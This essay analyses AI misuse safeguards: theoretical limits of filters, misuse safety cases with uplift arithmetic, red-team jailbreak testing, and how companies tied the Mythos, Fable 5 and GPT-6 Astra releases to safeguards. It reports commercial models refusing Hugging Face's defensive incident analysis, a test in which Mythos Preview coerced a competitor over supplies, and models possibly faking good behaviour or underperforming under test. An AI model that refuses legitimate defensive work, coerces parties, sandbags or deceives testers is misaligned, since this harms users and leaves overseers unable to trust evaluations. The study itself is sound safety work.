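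*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that attackers gain modestly this way on cybersecurity questions and more on biology questions. The obvious remedy is to look at many conversations together, and *Magnet* (2026) proposes doing so by tracking the capabilities a user builds up over separate sessions. This restores some of the context the model lacks when given a single request, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that judging an account is easier than judging a request. But a provider can only connect the sessions it knows about, so tracking does little to stop attackers who combine models from different companies.

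### The limits of filters

Several theorems suggest that no filter can catch everything harmful, though each depends on assumptions that limit what it proves. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, which proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs behave harmfully and others don't, so no filter can correctly judge every program that a model might write. But Rice's theorem assumes an ideal computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The long struggle to detect computer viruses is better evidence that the problem is hard in practice.

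A second theorem in *LLM Censorship* applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its output in any reversible way the user asks for, and that the filter has no information about which rewrites the user can reverse. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded version of a harmful one, so a filter that has to stop harmful content in every form must block either everything or nothing. The first assumption may not hold, because real models make mistakes when following complicated instructions, but tools that run code for the model make it more realistic. A developer can greatly reduce the problem by allowing only outputs from a list approved in advance, but that makes the model much less useful.

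Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to prove that, for some models, no filter on prompts can work. Their main theorem makes the following assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter cannot inspect the model's internal workings.
- There are many possible innocent prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a set amount of computing time.

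A model with enough time can solve such a puzzle, but a faster filter cannot, so the filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the filter is faster than the model on the grounds that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be made safe. They prove a related result for filters on outputs. For any model, there is a similar model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can identify the harmful outputs, even one that runs for longer than the model.

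These results prove that unfilterable models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that theoretical weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum, a digital currency network, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed artificial. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not support their broader conclusion that external filters cannot make AI safe. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every model and every attacker. A filter that let through one harmful request in 10,000 would fall short of that guarantee but might still keep expected harm below an acceptable threshold. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports tests in which more filtering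 reduced harmful output but never eliminated it, although the tests identified harmful output by crude keyword matching.

### The price of a system nobody can misuse

A developer could make the claim of outright safety nearly true by building a system that is useless for harmful purposes. A program that can only look up train times comes close. For a system with broader abilities, how much honest users would lose depends on how far they and attackers want the same knowledge.

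*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* quantifies this trade-off. One way to limit leakage is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing question would leak 1 bit and the limit is 0.05 bits, the system can answer only one time in 20, so honest users lose 95% of its usefulness wherever the rule applies. A better rule might reduce that loss, but the paper proves that under any rule, an honest user cannot learn more from an answer than the leakage limit plus two other amounts. One reflects how far the user's question differs from the attacker's, and the other what the answer would teach the attacker about permitted matters. If the user and the attacker want exactly the same knowledge, the first amount is zero, and neither can learn much of it.

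Software defence comes close to this case. After a break-in, a defender has to find out what the attacker's code did, which weaknesses it used and which machines it reached, usually by examining the code itself. An attacker might want the same analysis to improve the code. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out that a filter given only the code cannot take account of who submitted it.

In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its own systems. It reported that commercial AI services blocked its analysis of the evidence, so its team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers.

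Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000 requests a month to analyse attack code, 950 from defenders and 50 from attackers. If it refuses them all, it turns away 19 defenders for every attacker. If 40 of the attackers then switch to another model, it has denied help to only 10 attackers, or one for every 95 defenders. The defenders can switch too, but they may have to do so during an emergency, whereas attackers can choose their tools in advance. Refusal could still be right if those 10 attackers would have done enormous damage.

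Removing the ability from the model would hurt defenders even more than having the model refuse to use it. A provider can lift a refusal for customers it has vetted, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a model that cannot understand attack code is no use to any defender. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biology. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering, including much vaccine research.

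According to *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a user's stated purpose can help a provider sort requests, but it does not prove who the user is, and models can refuse honest users and believe dishonest ones. A provider that wants to help defenders without helping attackers therefore needs independent evidence of users' identity and role, and its safety claim depends on how well it checks them. Hugging Face avoided such checks by running a model itself, but it also had to do without a provider's filters and central updates.

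## How can a developer show that misuse risk is low enough?

Once a model has dangerous abilities, its developer has to argue that safeguards keep the risk of misuse below a threshold, because it can no longer argue that the model lacks those abilities. Test results alone cannot show that the risk is low enough. If testers needed 40 hours to get past a filter, the filter is clearly an obstacle, but the developer still doesn't know how many people with harmful aims would give up, or how much harm the others would do.

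### Safety cases

Several industries use safety cases to connect test results to decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases were formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since written safety cases for aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and British regulations require them for offshore installations.

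To write a safety case, a developer starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. A reader can then see which evidence supports which claim, and what else fails if one claim is false. The developer can choose its own safety measures but has to show that they are enough.

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe two kinds of safety case for misuse. If a model fails tests of dangerous abilities, the developer can argue that it lacks those abilities, which is called an inability argument. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on safeguards and on trial attacks against them. Shah and colleagues leave open how to estimate the amount of risk from the results of these attacks.

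A month later, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, proposed a way to show that misuse risk is low enough. Clymer also led the 2024 paper on inability arguments, but the 2025 paper starts with a model that has the dangerous ability. Three of its six authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example as one of several possible ways to let developers set thresholds on measured safeguard effectiveness and decide on releases accordingly.

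### The claims in the example

The developer in the example is hypothetical, and the authors leave the type of harm open. The developer wants to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards, does not add more than a threshold T of expected harm within some class of risks. Three claims have to be true for this to follow:

- The assistant could add that much harm only by helping novices along one particular route.
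- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, help along that route will not raise the risk above T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is in use.

The claim that begins with "if" is a claim of conditional safety. It does not by itself imply that the assistant is safe, just as "the bridge will hold if nobody removes the bolts" does not imply that the bridge will hold. The overall conclusion also depends on the claim that the safeguards will last, so that claim is equally important.

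The conditional claim has much more detailed support than the claim that the safeguards will last. It rests on several layers of narrower claims about testers, requests and calculations. To show that the safeguards will last, Clymer and colleagues cite the developer's own commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That judgement would be wrong if a criminal group stole the model's parameters, and the developer would break its commitments if it loosened its filters because customers complained.

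### The assumed attacker

The example assumes the attacker is a novice, meaning one person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. In the ranking given earlier, this is a claim of safety against a named class of attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that misuse evaluations should specify which attackers they model, so that outsiders can scrutinise the assumptions and compare systems more meaningfully.

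The novice faces several safeguards. The developer has trained the assistant to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check both requests and answers. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, and identity checks make it hard to open a new account. The developer also pays people who report weaknesses, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and classifiers against newly found weaknesses.

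Experts on the threat then write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. The set should cover each stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would ask about them. The experts keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards, which might otherwise tune its filters to those particular requests. If some requests are too dangerous to show even to the testers, the developer can replace them with milder ones, but only if it can show that these are a fair substitute, for example because it trained its safeguards to refuse both equally thoroughly.

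### Measuring the effort that safeguards impose

The developer pays a red team to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Some members are contractors hired for their skill, who earn a wage plus a bonus for success. Others are members of the public, who earn money only when they succeed. None should own shares in the company, because a shareholder might prefer not to find a reason to delay a release. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, to stop the rest from getting bored or lazy.

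The testers get every advantage a novice would have, and some that a novice would not. They can tackle the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. They can search the internet and buy anything a novice could afford. They must know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would, so if the developer publishes a description of its filters, the testers must have it too. If these testers need a long time to get past the safeguards, a novice will probably need longer.

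The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the answer from an unprotected assistant). It then plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time that tester has spent evading the safeguards. This plot is the tester's safeguard evasion cost curve.

Account bans would disrupt this measurement, because a banned tester produces no more data. In the main test, the developer therefore only tells testers when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their recorded time for each ban. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust this time for illegal methods that testers cannot use. For example, if a tester would have received three bans and replacing an account takes 20 hours, the developer adds 60 hours.

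If retraining happened only once a day during testing, a tester who found a weakness could use it to fulfil the whole set of requests in an afternoon. A novice would gain less, because experts in the example judge that nobody on this route benefits from more than three answers a day. The developer therefore retrains during testing after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

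### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues define the assistant's uplift as the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk without any assistant:

uplift = R(post) − R(none)

Each risk is the expected harm in a year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The curve p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the actor spends time t on it, and f(t) is the distribution of the time that actors are willing to spend. The integral is therefore the average chance of success over all actors. Experts estimate a, D, f and p_none, the curve for actors without an assistant. They also use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate p_pre, the curve for actors with an unprotected assistant.

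The red team's results give the curve with safeguards, p_post:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests an actor makes, Q is the number made per unit of time with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading safeguards. An actor who needs 30 answers and makes one useful request a day would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If the safeguards add a day per request, the same progress takes 60 days. The actor's chance of success after 60 days with safeguards is then the same as after 30 days without them.

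In at least one version of the paper, the formula for R(none) contains p_pre where it needs p_none. This must be a mistake, because with p_pre an unprotected assistant would have an uplift of zero. An assistant with any effective safeguard would then appear to prevent harm that would have happened without the assistant.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 attempts a year and that each success does 1,000 units of harm. Half the actors give up after 2 months and half after 6. Each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and 1 point with the unprotected assistant.

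| Situation | Chance of success after 2 months | Chance of success after 6 months | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.4% | 1.2% | 80 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 6% | 400 | 320 |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 1% | 3% | 200 | 120 |
| Safeguards quadruple the time needed | 0.5% | 1.5% | 100 | 20 |

In the second row, for example, the average chance of success is 4%, so 10 attempts lead to 0.4 successes and 400 units of harm. Subtracting the 80 units that would have happened anyway leaves 320. If T is 100 units, safeguards must multiply the time needed by at least about 2.2, so doubling it is not enough but quadrupling it is.

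At a factor of five, the uplift is zero, because the assistant wastes as much of the actor's time as it saves. Above five, the formula gives a negative uplift, which would imply that the assistant protects the public. This is possible if actors keep struggling with the filters, but some would notice the delay and go back to working without the assistant. Clymer and colleagues assume that actors make the same requests as before and just take longer, so the formula doesn't account for people who give up on the assistant.

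The risk also depends on whether the safeguards last. In the same example, if safeguards that quadruple the time needed stop working, the uplift returns to 320 units. If there is a 10% chance that they will be missing for the whole year, the expected uplift is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 320 = 50 units, 32 of which come from the case without safeguards. If the chance were above about 27%, the expected uplift would exceed T even though the conditional claim was true.

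### The one-month deadline

Safeguards often weaken after release because many more people start probing them. Someone with no wish to cause harm may find a way past them and share it, and a novice may then use it. The developer in the example deals with this through three policies:

- It tests the assistant before release and releases it only if the estimated risk is below T.
- It keeps testing after release, and lets testers search for months, including on social media and black markets.
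- If a test predicts that the risk will exceed T, it improves the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, restricts access to the assistant.

Clymer and colleagues admit that one month is arbitrary. To see whether a month would be quick enough in their example, they ran many simulations where novices began attempts at random times and all the safeguards suddenly failed. The yearly rate of harm rose, crossed T three months after the failure and eventually levelled off. A developer that noticed the failure at once and acted within a month would have done so well before the rate crossed T.

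The rise is gradual because an actor who is about to finish when the safeguards fail gets little benefit from the failure, while one who has just started gets a lot. The invented example behaves in the same way if harm occurs only at the end of a successful attempt, and attempts end at a steady rate through the year. For safeguards that had quadrupled the time needed, the uplift would change as follows:

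| Months since the safeguards failed | Uplift (units per year) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 95 |
| 2 | 170 |
| 3 | 208 |
| 6 | 320 |

The uplift passes 100 after about 32 days, so a developer that took a week to notice the failure and a month to correct it would be too late. In the published simulation, the developer could have taken nearly two months to notice the failure and still corrected it in time. The three-month figure therefore depends on the chosen inputs, and a developer would have to repeat the simulation with its own.

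The simulation also assumes that a publicly known weakness does not lead more people to attempt misuse. That seems doubtful, since news of an easy method could attract people who would not otherwise have bothered. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers hold drills before release to learn how quickly they can respond.

### Fast harms and skilled attackers

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a one-month deadline is no use against harm that takes days, and they leave such cases as an open question. They also consider their method hard to apply when an attacker needs only a few answers, because one brief gap in the safeguards might be enough to get them. Some cyberattacks could fit both descriptions, such as the one Mythos wrote for Windows in about half an hour. The method suits slow projects that need a lot of help, such as a novice trying to master an unfamiliar laboratory technique.

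Harms that can be caused in many ways are also hard to assess, because no set of test requests can represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a task that is especially easy or looks especially harmless. If testers cannot get help even with that task, they probably cannot get help with others of the same kind. But the task may look so ordinary that the assistant has to help honest users with it, like writing the emails in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example.

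The example does not show that the safeguards would stop skilled attackers. It leaves them out on the grounds that the assistant could push the risk above T only by helping novices, which depends on how experts interpret the tests of the model's abilities. Leaving them out may be reasonable if skilled attackers don't need the assistant, but is much less convincing if the assistant also saves them time.

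A few actors who can easily get past the safeguards could change the result. Suppose 3 of the 10 actors in the invented example can do so without delay but are otherwise no better than the rest. Each of those three adds 32 units of uplift, and the other seven add 2 units each. The total is 110, so the assistant fails, although the safeguards still quadruple the time most actors need.

The number of attempts may also depend on the assistant, since people who once considered a crime beyond them might try it with expert help. The uplift model uses the same number of attempts with or without the assistant, which can affect risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. If the assistant's release raised the number of attempts from 10 to 20 a year, the safeguards that quadruple the time needed would leave 200 units of harm. Subtracting the original 80 gives an uplift of 120, which is above T.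 Safeguards could also reduce the number of attempts, since a few refusals and a warning might deter some people entirely.

### Uncertain estimates

Nobody has good data on most of the inputs. In its report on the risks of Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data were lacking. It still found them useful for deciding which scenarios to prioritise. But an estimate good enough to rank scenarios may be far too rough to show whether a risk is above or below a threshold.

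Errors in some inputs matter more than errors in others. In the invented example, if there were four times as many attempts as estimated, both with and without the assistant, the uplift would rise from 20 to 80, and the safeguards that quadruple the time needed would still pass. But if the experts underestimated the unprotected assistant, and each month with it really adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 1, the harm with safeguards would be 200 units instead of 100. The uplift would then rise sixfold, from 20 to 120. This error has such a large effect because uplift is the difference between two numbers that were close together, 100 units of harm with the safeguarded assistant and 80 without the assistant.

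Developers can easily underestimate what a model can do. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which better tools and prompting raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. Trials with human volunteers can help measure how much difference a model makes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes one from March 2026, in which some novices used several advanced models for biosecurity knowledge tasks while others had only internet search. But people who answer questions better with a model's help may still be unable to do the work itself.

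Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model" and recommend caution wherever the conclusion depends on its details. A developer can compensate for the uncertainty by choosing pessimistic values for every input, but the final figure may then be so high that it raises false alarms and burdens companies for no benefit. Clymer and colleagues think even an uncertain model is generally better than none. This seems right as long as the developer publishes the range of plausible results along with the central estimate. Reporting "20 units, with a limit of 100" makes the assistant sound much safer than reporting "between 5 and 150".

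### Models that behave differently under test

The safety case also assumes that the assistant behaves the same way with testers as it will with users. Clymer and colleagues consider three ways this could be false. The model might misbehave too rarely for tests to show it, someone might have tampered with its training data, or the model might be pretending to share its developer's aims until the tests are over. They find all three implausible in this case. A deceptive model would have to refuse the testers and then help novices cause large-scale harm, and they see no likely goal that would lead it to do so. They also judged in 2025 that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing.

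The argument about goals is fairly strong, but the judgement about ability looks weaker now that models such as Mythos 5.2 sometimes output statements that they may be in a test. A model must detect a test to cheat on it, though detecting a test is not itself cheating.

A model that underperformed in tests of dangerous abilities would also spoil the calculation, because the experts base the unprotected curve on those tests and would set it too low. The reason for the underperformance wouldn't matter, and the model need not be trying to help criminals. Shah and colleagues give the risk of underperformance as one reason for developers to work hard at drawing out a model's full abilities.

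### What developers and governments ask for

AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers, and Clymer and colleagues built their example around them:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, ideally including which attackers they have to stop and on what assumptions.
2. Describe the safeguards, including those that stop people from reaching the system, those that stop harmful use by people who have reached it, and those that keep the other two working over time.
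3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

The steps do not require a developer to calculate an uplift, so it could follow them all and still decide by judgement. The institute does, however, recommend that third parties either gather or assess the evidence, and it sees value in publishing the final justification with sensitive details removed. The steps do not cover protecting the model from theft, so a developer needs separate evidence of that protection to show that its safeguards will last.

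In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described assessments that include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. The company's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds meant to give a warning before a model reaches those levels. If a model reaches a critical capability level, a safety case supplements the company's assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

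Clymer and colleagues compare an estimate with T, whereas Google DeepMind weighs several considerations: how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often related harm has happened and how severe it was, and what other public models offer. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It acknowledges in its framework that these assessments often involve subjective analysis, and it aims for measures proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation".

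This approach avoids false precision, but it makes the decision harder to check. An outsider who disagreed with an input to the uplift model could change it and see whether the assistant still passed, which is impossible with a list of considerations without stated weights. The comparison with other models also brings back the problem of baselines. If rivals' models had already raised the baseline harm in the invented example from 80 units to 160, the safeguards that only double the time needed would pass, with an uplift of 40. Clymer and colleagues do not settle whether "no AI assistant" means no AI at all or only no product from this developer, so a company could use their formula with either baseline.

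All of these methods need evidence that is scarce in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that there is limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of leading models, reports that several did not meet even a minimal standard for resisting widely available attack methods.

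GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* adds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It finds that current evaluations focus on safeguards in the model and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It also recommends a separate report for each major way of offering a model, so Fable and Mythos, for example, would need separate assessments.

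### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the method. They mainly object that the safety argument starts too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the evidence. In their view, AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers could not find a serious problem with it.

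This is partly true of the example in Clymer and colleagues' survey. The example assumes that the assistant has a dangerous ability, whereas a traditional safety engineer would first ask whether the developer could have built it without one. Clymer and colleagues mention removing dangerous material from the training data, but they doubt that this would work well, since the same knowledge often has good uses. The safety case would still be better if it explained why the developer could not remove the hazard. The complaint does not apply after release, because testing continues throughout and the developer may have to restrict access depending on the results.

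Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", a safety case that merely confirms what an organisation already wanted to do. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They report a similar criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk.

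The uplift model offers some protection against this, because its result can rule out a release. But the developer has a stake in that result and chooses both the threshold and the experts. The example uses expert judgement as evidence at seven points, including whether the requests are representative and whether the inputs are pessimistic enough. Feakins and colleagues criticise another AI safety case for attaching evidence to a claim without an argument to connect them. Citing expert agreement has the same weakness unless the developer explains why the experts agreed and what would have changed their minds.

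Their most practical suggestion is to apply a principle from British safety regulation to risks below the threshold. The principle is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an organisation should keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the invented example, an uplift of 20 is well below the limit of 100, so the developer could stop there. Under the British principle, it would also have to consider whether a cheap extra measure, such as a stricter identity check, could bring the uplift down to 10. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to respond to new weaknesses as fast as they feasibly can, even when the risk is below T, but their formal argument does not require it.

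Feakins and colleagues present an alternative that covers development, release and the period afterwards. It treats biological and similar weapons as one hazard and deceptive models as another. It covers more of a model's life than the example does, but it is only a basic outline and does not estimate how much risk would remain. A developer could use it to organise its evidence, but would still need something like the uplift model to decide whether the safeguards were strong enough. None of the AI safety cases in their survey had been formally peer reviewed, which they attribute to how fast the field works.

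## What do AI companies claim when they release or restrict a model?

In April 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic limited the release because hackers might misuse a wider one. The programme, called Project Glasswing, gave defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool.

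Anthropic was claiming that the model was safe enough for these partners to use. It made no such claim about public use, because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted. Anthropic recalled in June that it had hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

The choice of partners did not address the model's own behaviour. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes an internal test in which Mythos Preview behaved like a ruthless executive. It made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control prices.

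Later releases came with more elaborate conditions. The last column below is mostly inferred from how the safeguards work, but Anthropic names theft by a state as a remaining danger for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

| Release | Users | Safeguards | Attackers considered | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | A few technology and security companies | Choice of partners | Hackers among the general public | Dishonest staff at a partner; thieves who copy the model |
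| Fable 5 (June) | Everyone | Filters that hand risky requests to an older model; 30-day storage of all traffic | Novices, criminals and well-funded teams using the product | A state that steals the model |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Glasswing partners, then selected biologists | Vetting and 30-day storage, with some filters lifted | Anyone without vetting | Dishonest staff at a partner, until monitoring catches them; a state that steals the model |
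| GPT-6 Astra, general version (September) | Ordinary customers | Refusal training, filters, stricter limits on suspicious accounts, monitoring of the model's own actions | Malicious users in general | Thieves who copy the model |
| GPT-6 Astra, advanced cyber work (September) | A small group of testers, then other defenders | Choice of users, plus monitoring | Malicious users without approval | Dishonest approved users, until monitoring catches them; thieves who copy the model |

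### How frameworks tie release to safeguards

Anthropic decides on releases under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI under its Preparedness Framework. Like Google DeepMind's, these written safety frameworks define dangerous levels of ability in advance. The company can still release a model that has reached one of these levels, but only with certain protections in place.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes how the company judges a model's risks. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's specialists test the model and write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement. If the necessary safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may spend less effort deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold, since the answer would change little.

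In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy, which had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays an objection from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

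The rewrite added a condition about rivals to a promise that had concerned only Anthropic's own safeguards. One argument for the condition is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful competitor takes its place. But every company in a close race could use the same argument, and then none of them would pause. The current policy does require Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of all its models, as well as a separate analysis of any model significantly more capable than those it has already covered.

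### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Fable 5's new filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and work on building the most advanced AI models. Anthropic reported that in more than 95% of sessions the filters sent no requests to the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

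Anthropic uses two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It admits that the CB-2 judgement is much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

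These statements are compatible because CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace experts, not on whether it can help them. A model that doubled a skilled team's chance of success would be dangerous, but it would stay below CB-2 if the team still needed its own specialists. The threshold is therefore a poor measure of expected harm, which Anthropic assesses separately. It considers the risk of a catastrophe from new weapons low but significantly uncertain, and higher than for any previous model.

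The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise in defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them plant disease specialists and three generalists, each worked with Mythos 5 and an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all the specialist pairs, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

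With only six pairs, that is weak evidence. If all the pairs were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places one time in five by chance. The exercise also had no pairs working without the model, so nobody measured how long the plans would have taken without AI. Graders estimated an average of 72.5 working days, compared with the 16 hours the pairs spent.

Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 mainly because it rarely produced new ideas and had poor strategic judgement. The model sometimes carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic could not test the model's designs in a laboratory, so the cases for and against this decision both rest on experts' opinions of written plans.

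The verdict mattered less than it might have, because Anthropic added the broader biology filters to Fable 5 anyway. But filters cannot stop somebody who has stolen the model. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt "could have a significant chance" of getting the unprotected biological abilities. It replies that such states do not seem to be making this a priority, and that the risk of such access is no higher than for other models on the market. The second reply ignores the size of the harm, because stealing a more capable model does more damage than stealing a less capable one, even if both are equally easy to steal.

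### How long the cyber filters should last

The claim about cyberattacks depends even more on the filters. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without safeguards, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88% of trials, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 because the filters send such requests to the older model. In one set of capability tests, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Because the conclusion compares Fable 5 with Anthropic's own previous product, it leaves out any help Opus 4.8 already gave attackers.

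Anthropic makes a more limited claim about people who try to get past the filters. It expects the filters to "hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". Outsiders can test this claim because it specifies both the attacker and the period. After those few days, safety depends on how quickly Anthropic notices a successful method and repairs the filters, which is partly why it stores traffic.

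In its launch post, Anthropic cites a contest in which outsiders spent over 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks most or all forbidden cyber tasks. According to the system card, the public part of the contest, which produced about 100,000 attempts, used Opus 4.8 with similar filters rather than Fable 5. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, none successful.

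The UK AI Security Institute tested the final filters and made faster progress. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer single forbidden questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on this when Anthropic released Fable 5. The institute warned that these times do not show how Fable 5's safeguards compare with those of other models.

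The US government intervened three days after the release. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak that could expose Fable 5's cyber abilities, and that Anthropic then had 90 minutes to take both models down. The order barred foreign nationals from using them. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* reports that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not reliably enforce the ban.

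Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Trump Tightens Grip On AI, Asks OpenAI To Limit GPT-5.6 Release*, it argued that applying that standard would essentially force developers to stop releasing new models. This is consistent with its statement at launch that it could probably never prevent jailbreaks completely and aimed to make them slow and costly. The government evidently set a stricter limit, at least for a model with these abilities.

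Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 remained offline (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because Anthropic knew who its users were. Both versions later returned.

### Astra's Critical rating

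On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level, the first of its models to be so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two definitions, either of which is enough:

- Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them.
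- Given only a general goal, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI still planned to release Astra to its customers because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers but kept the unfiltered version from the public. A company's threshold labels are therefore a poor guide to how tightly it restricts a model, and are hard to compare between companies.

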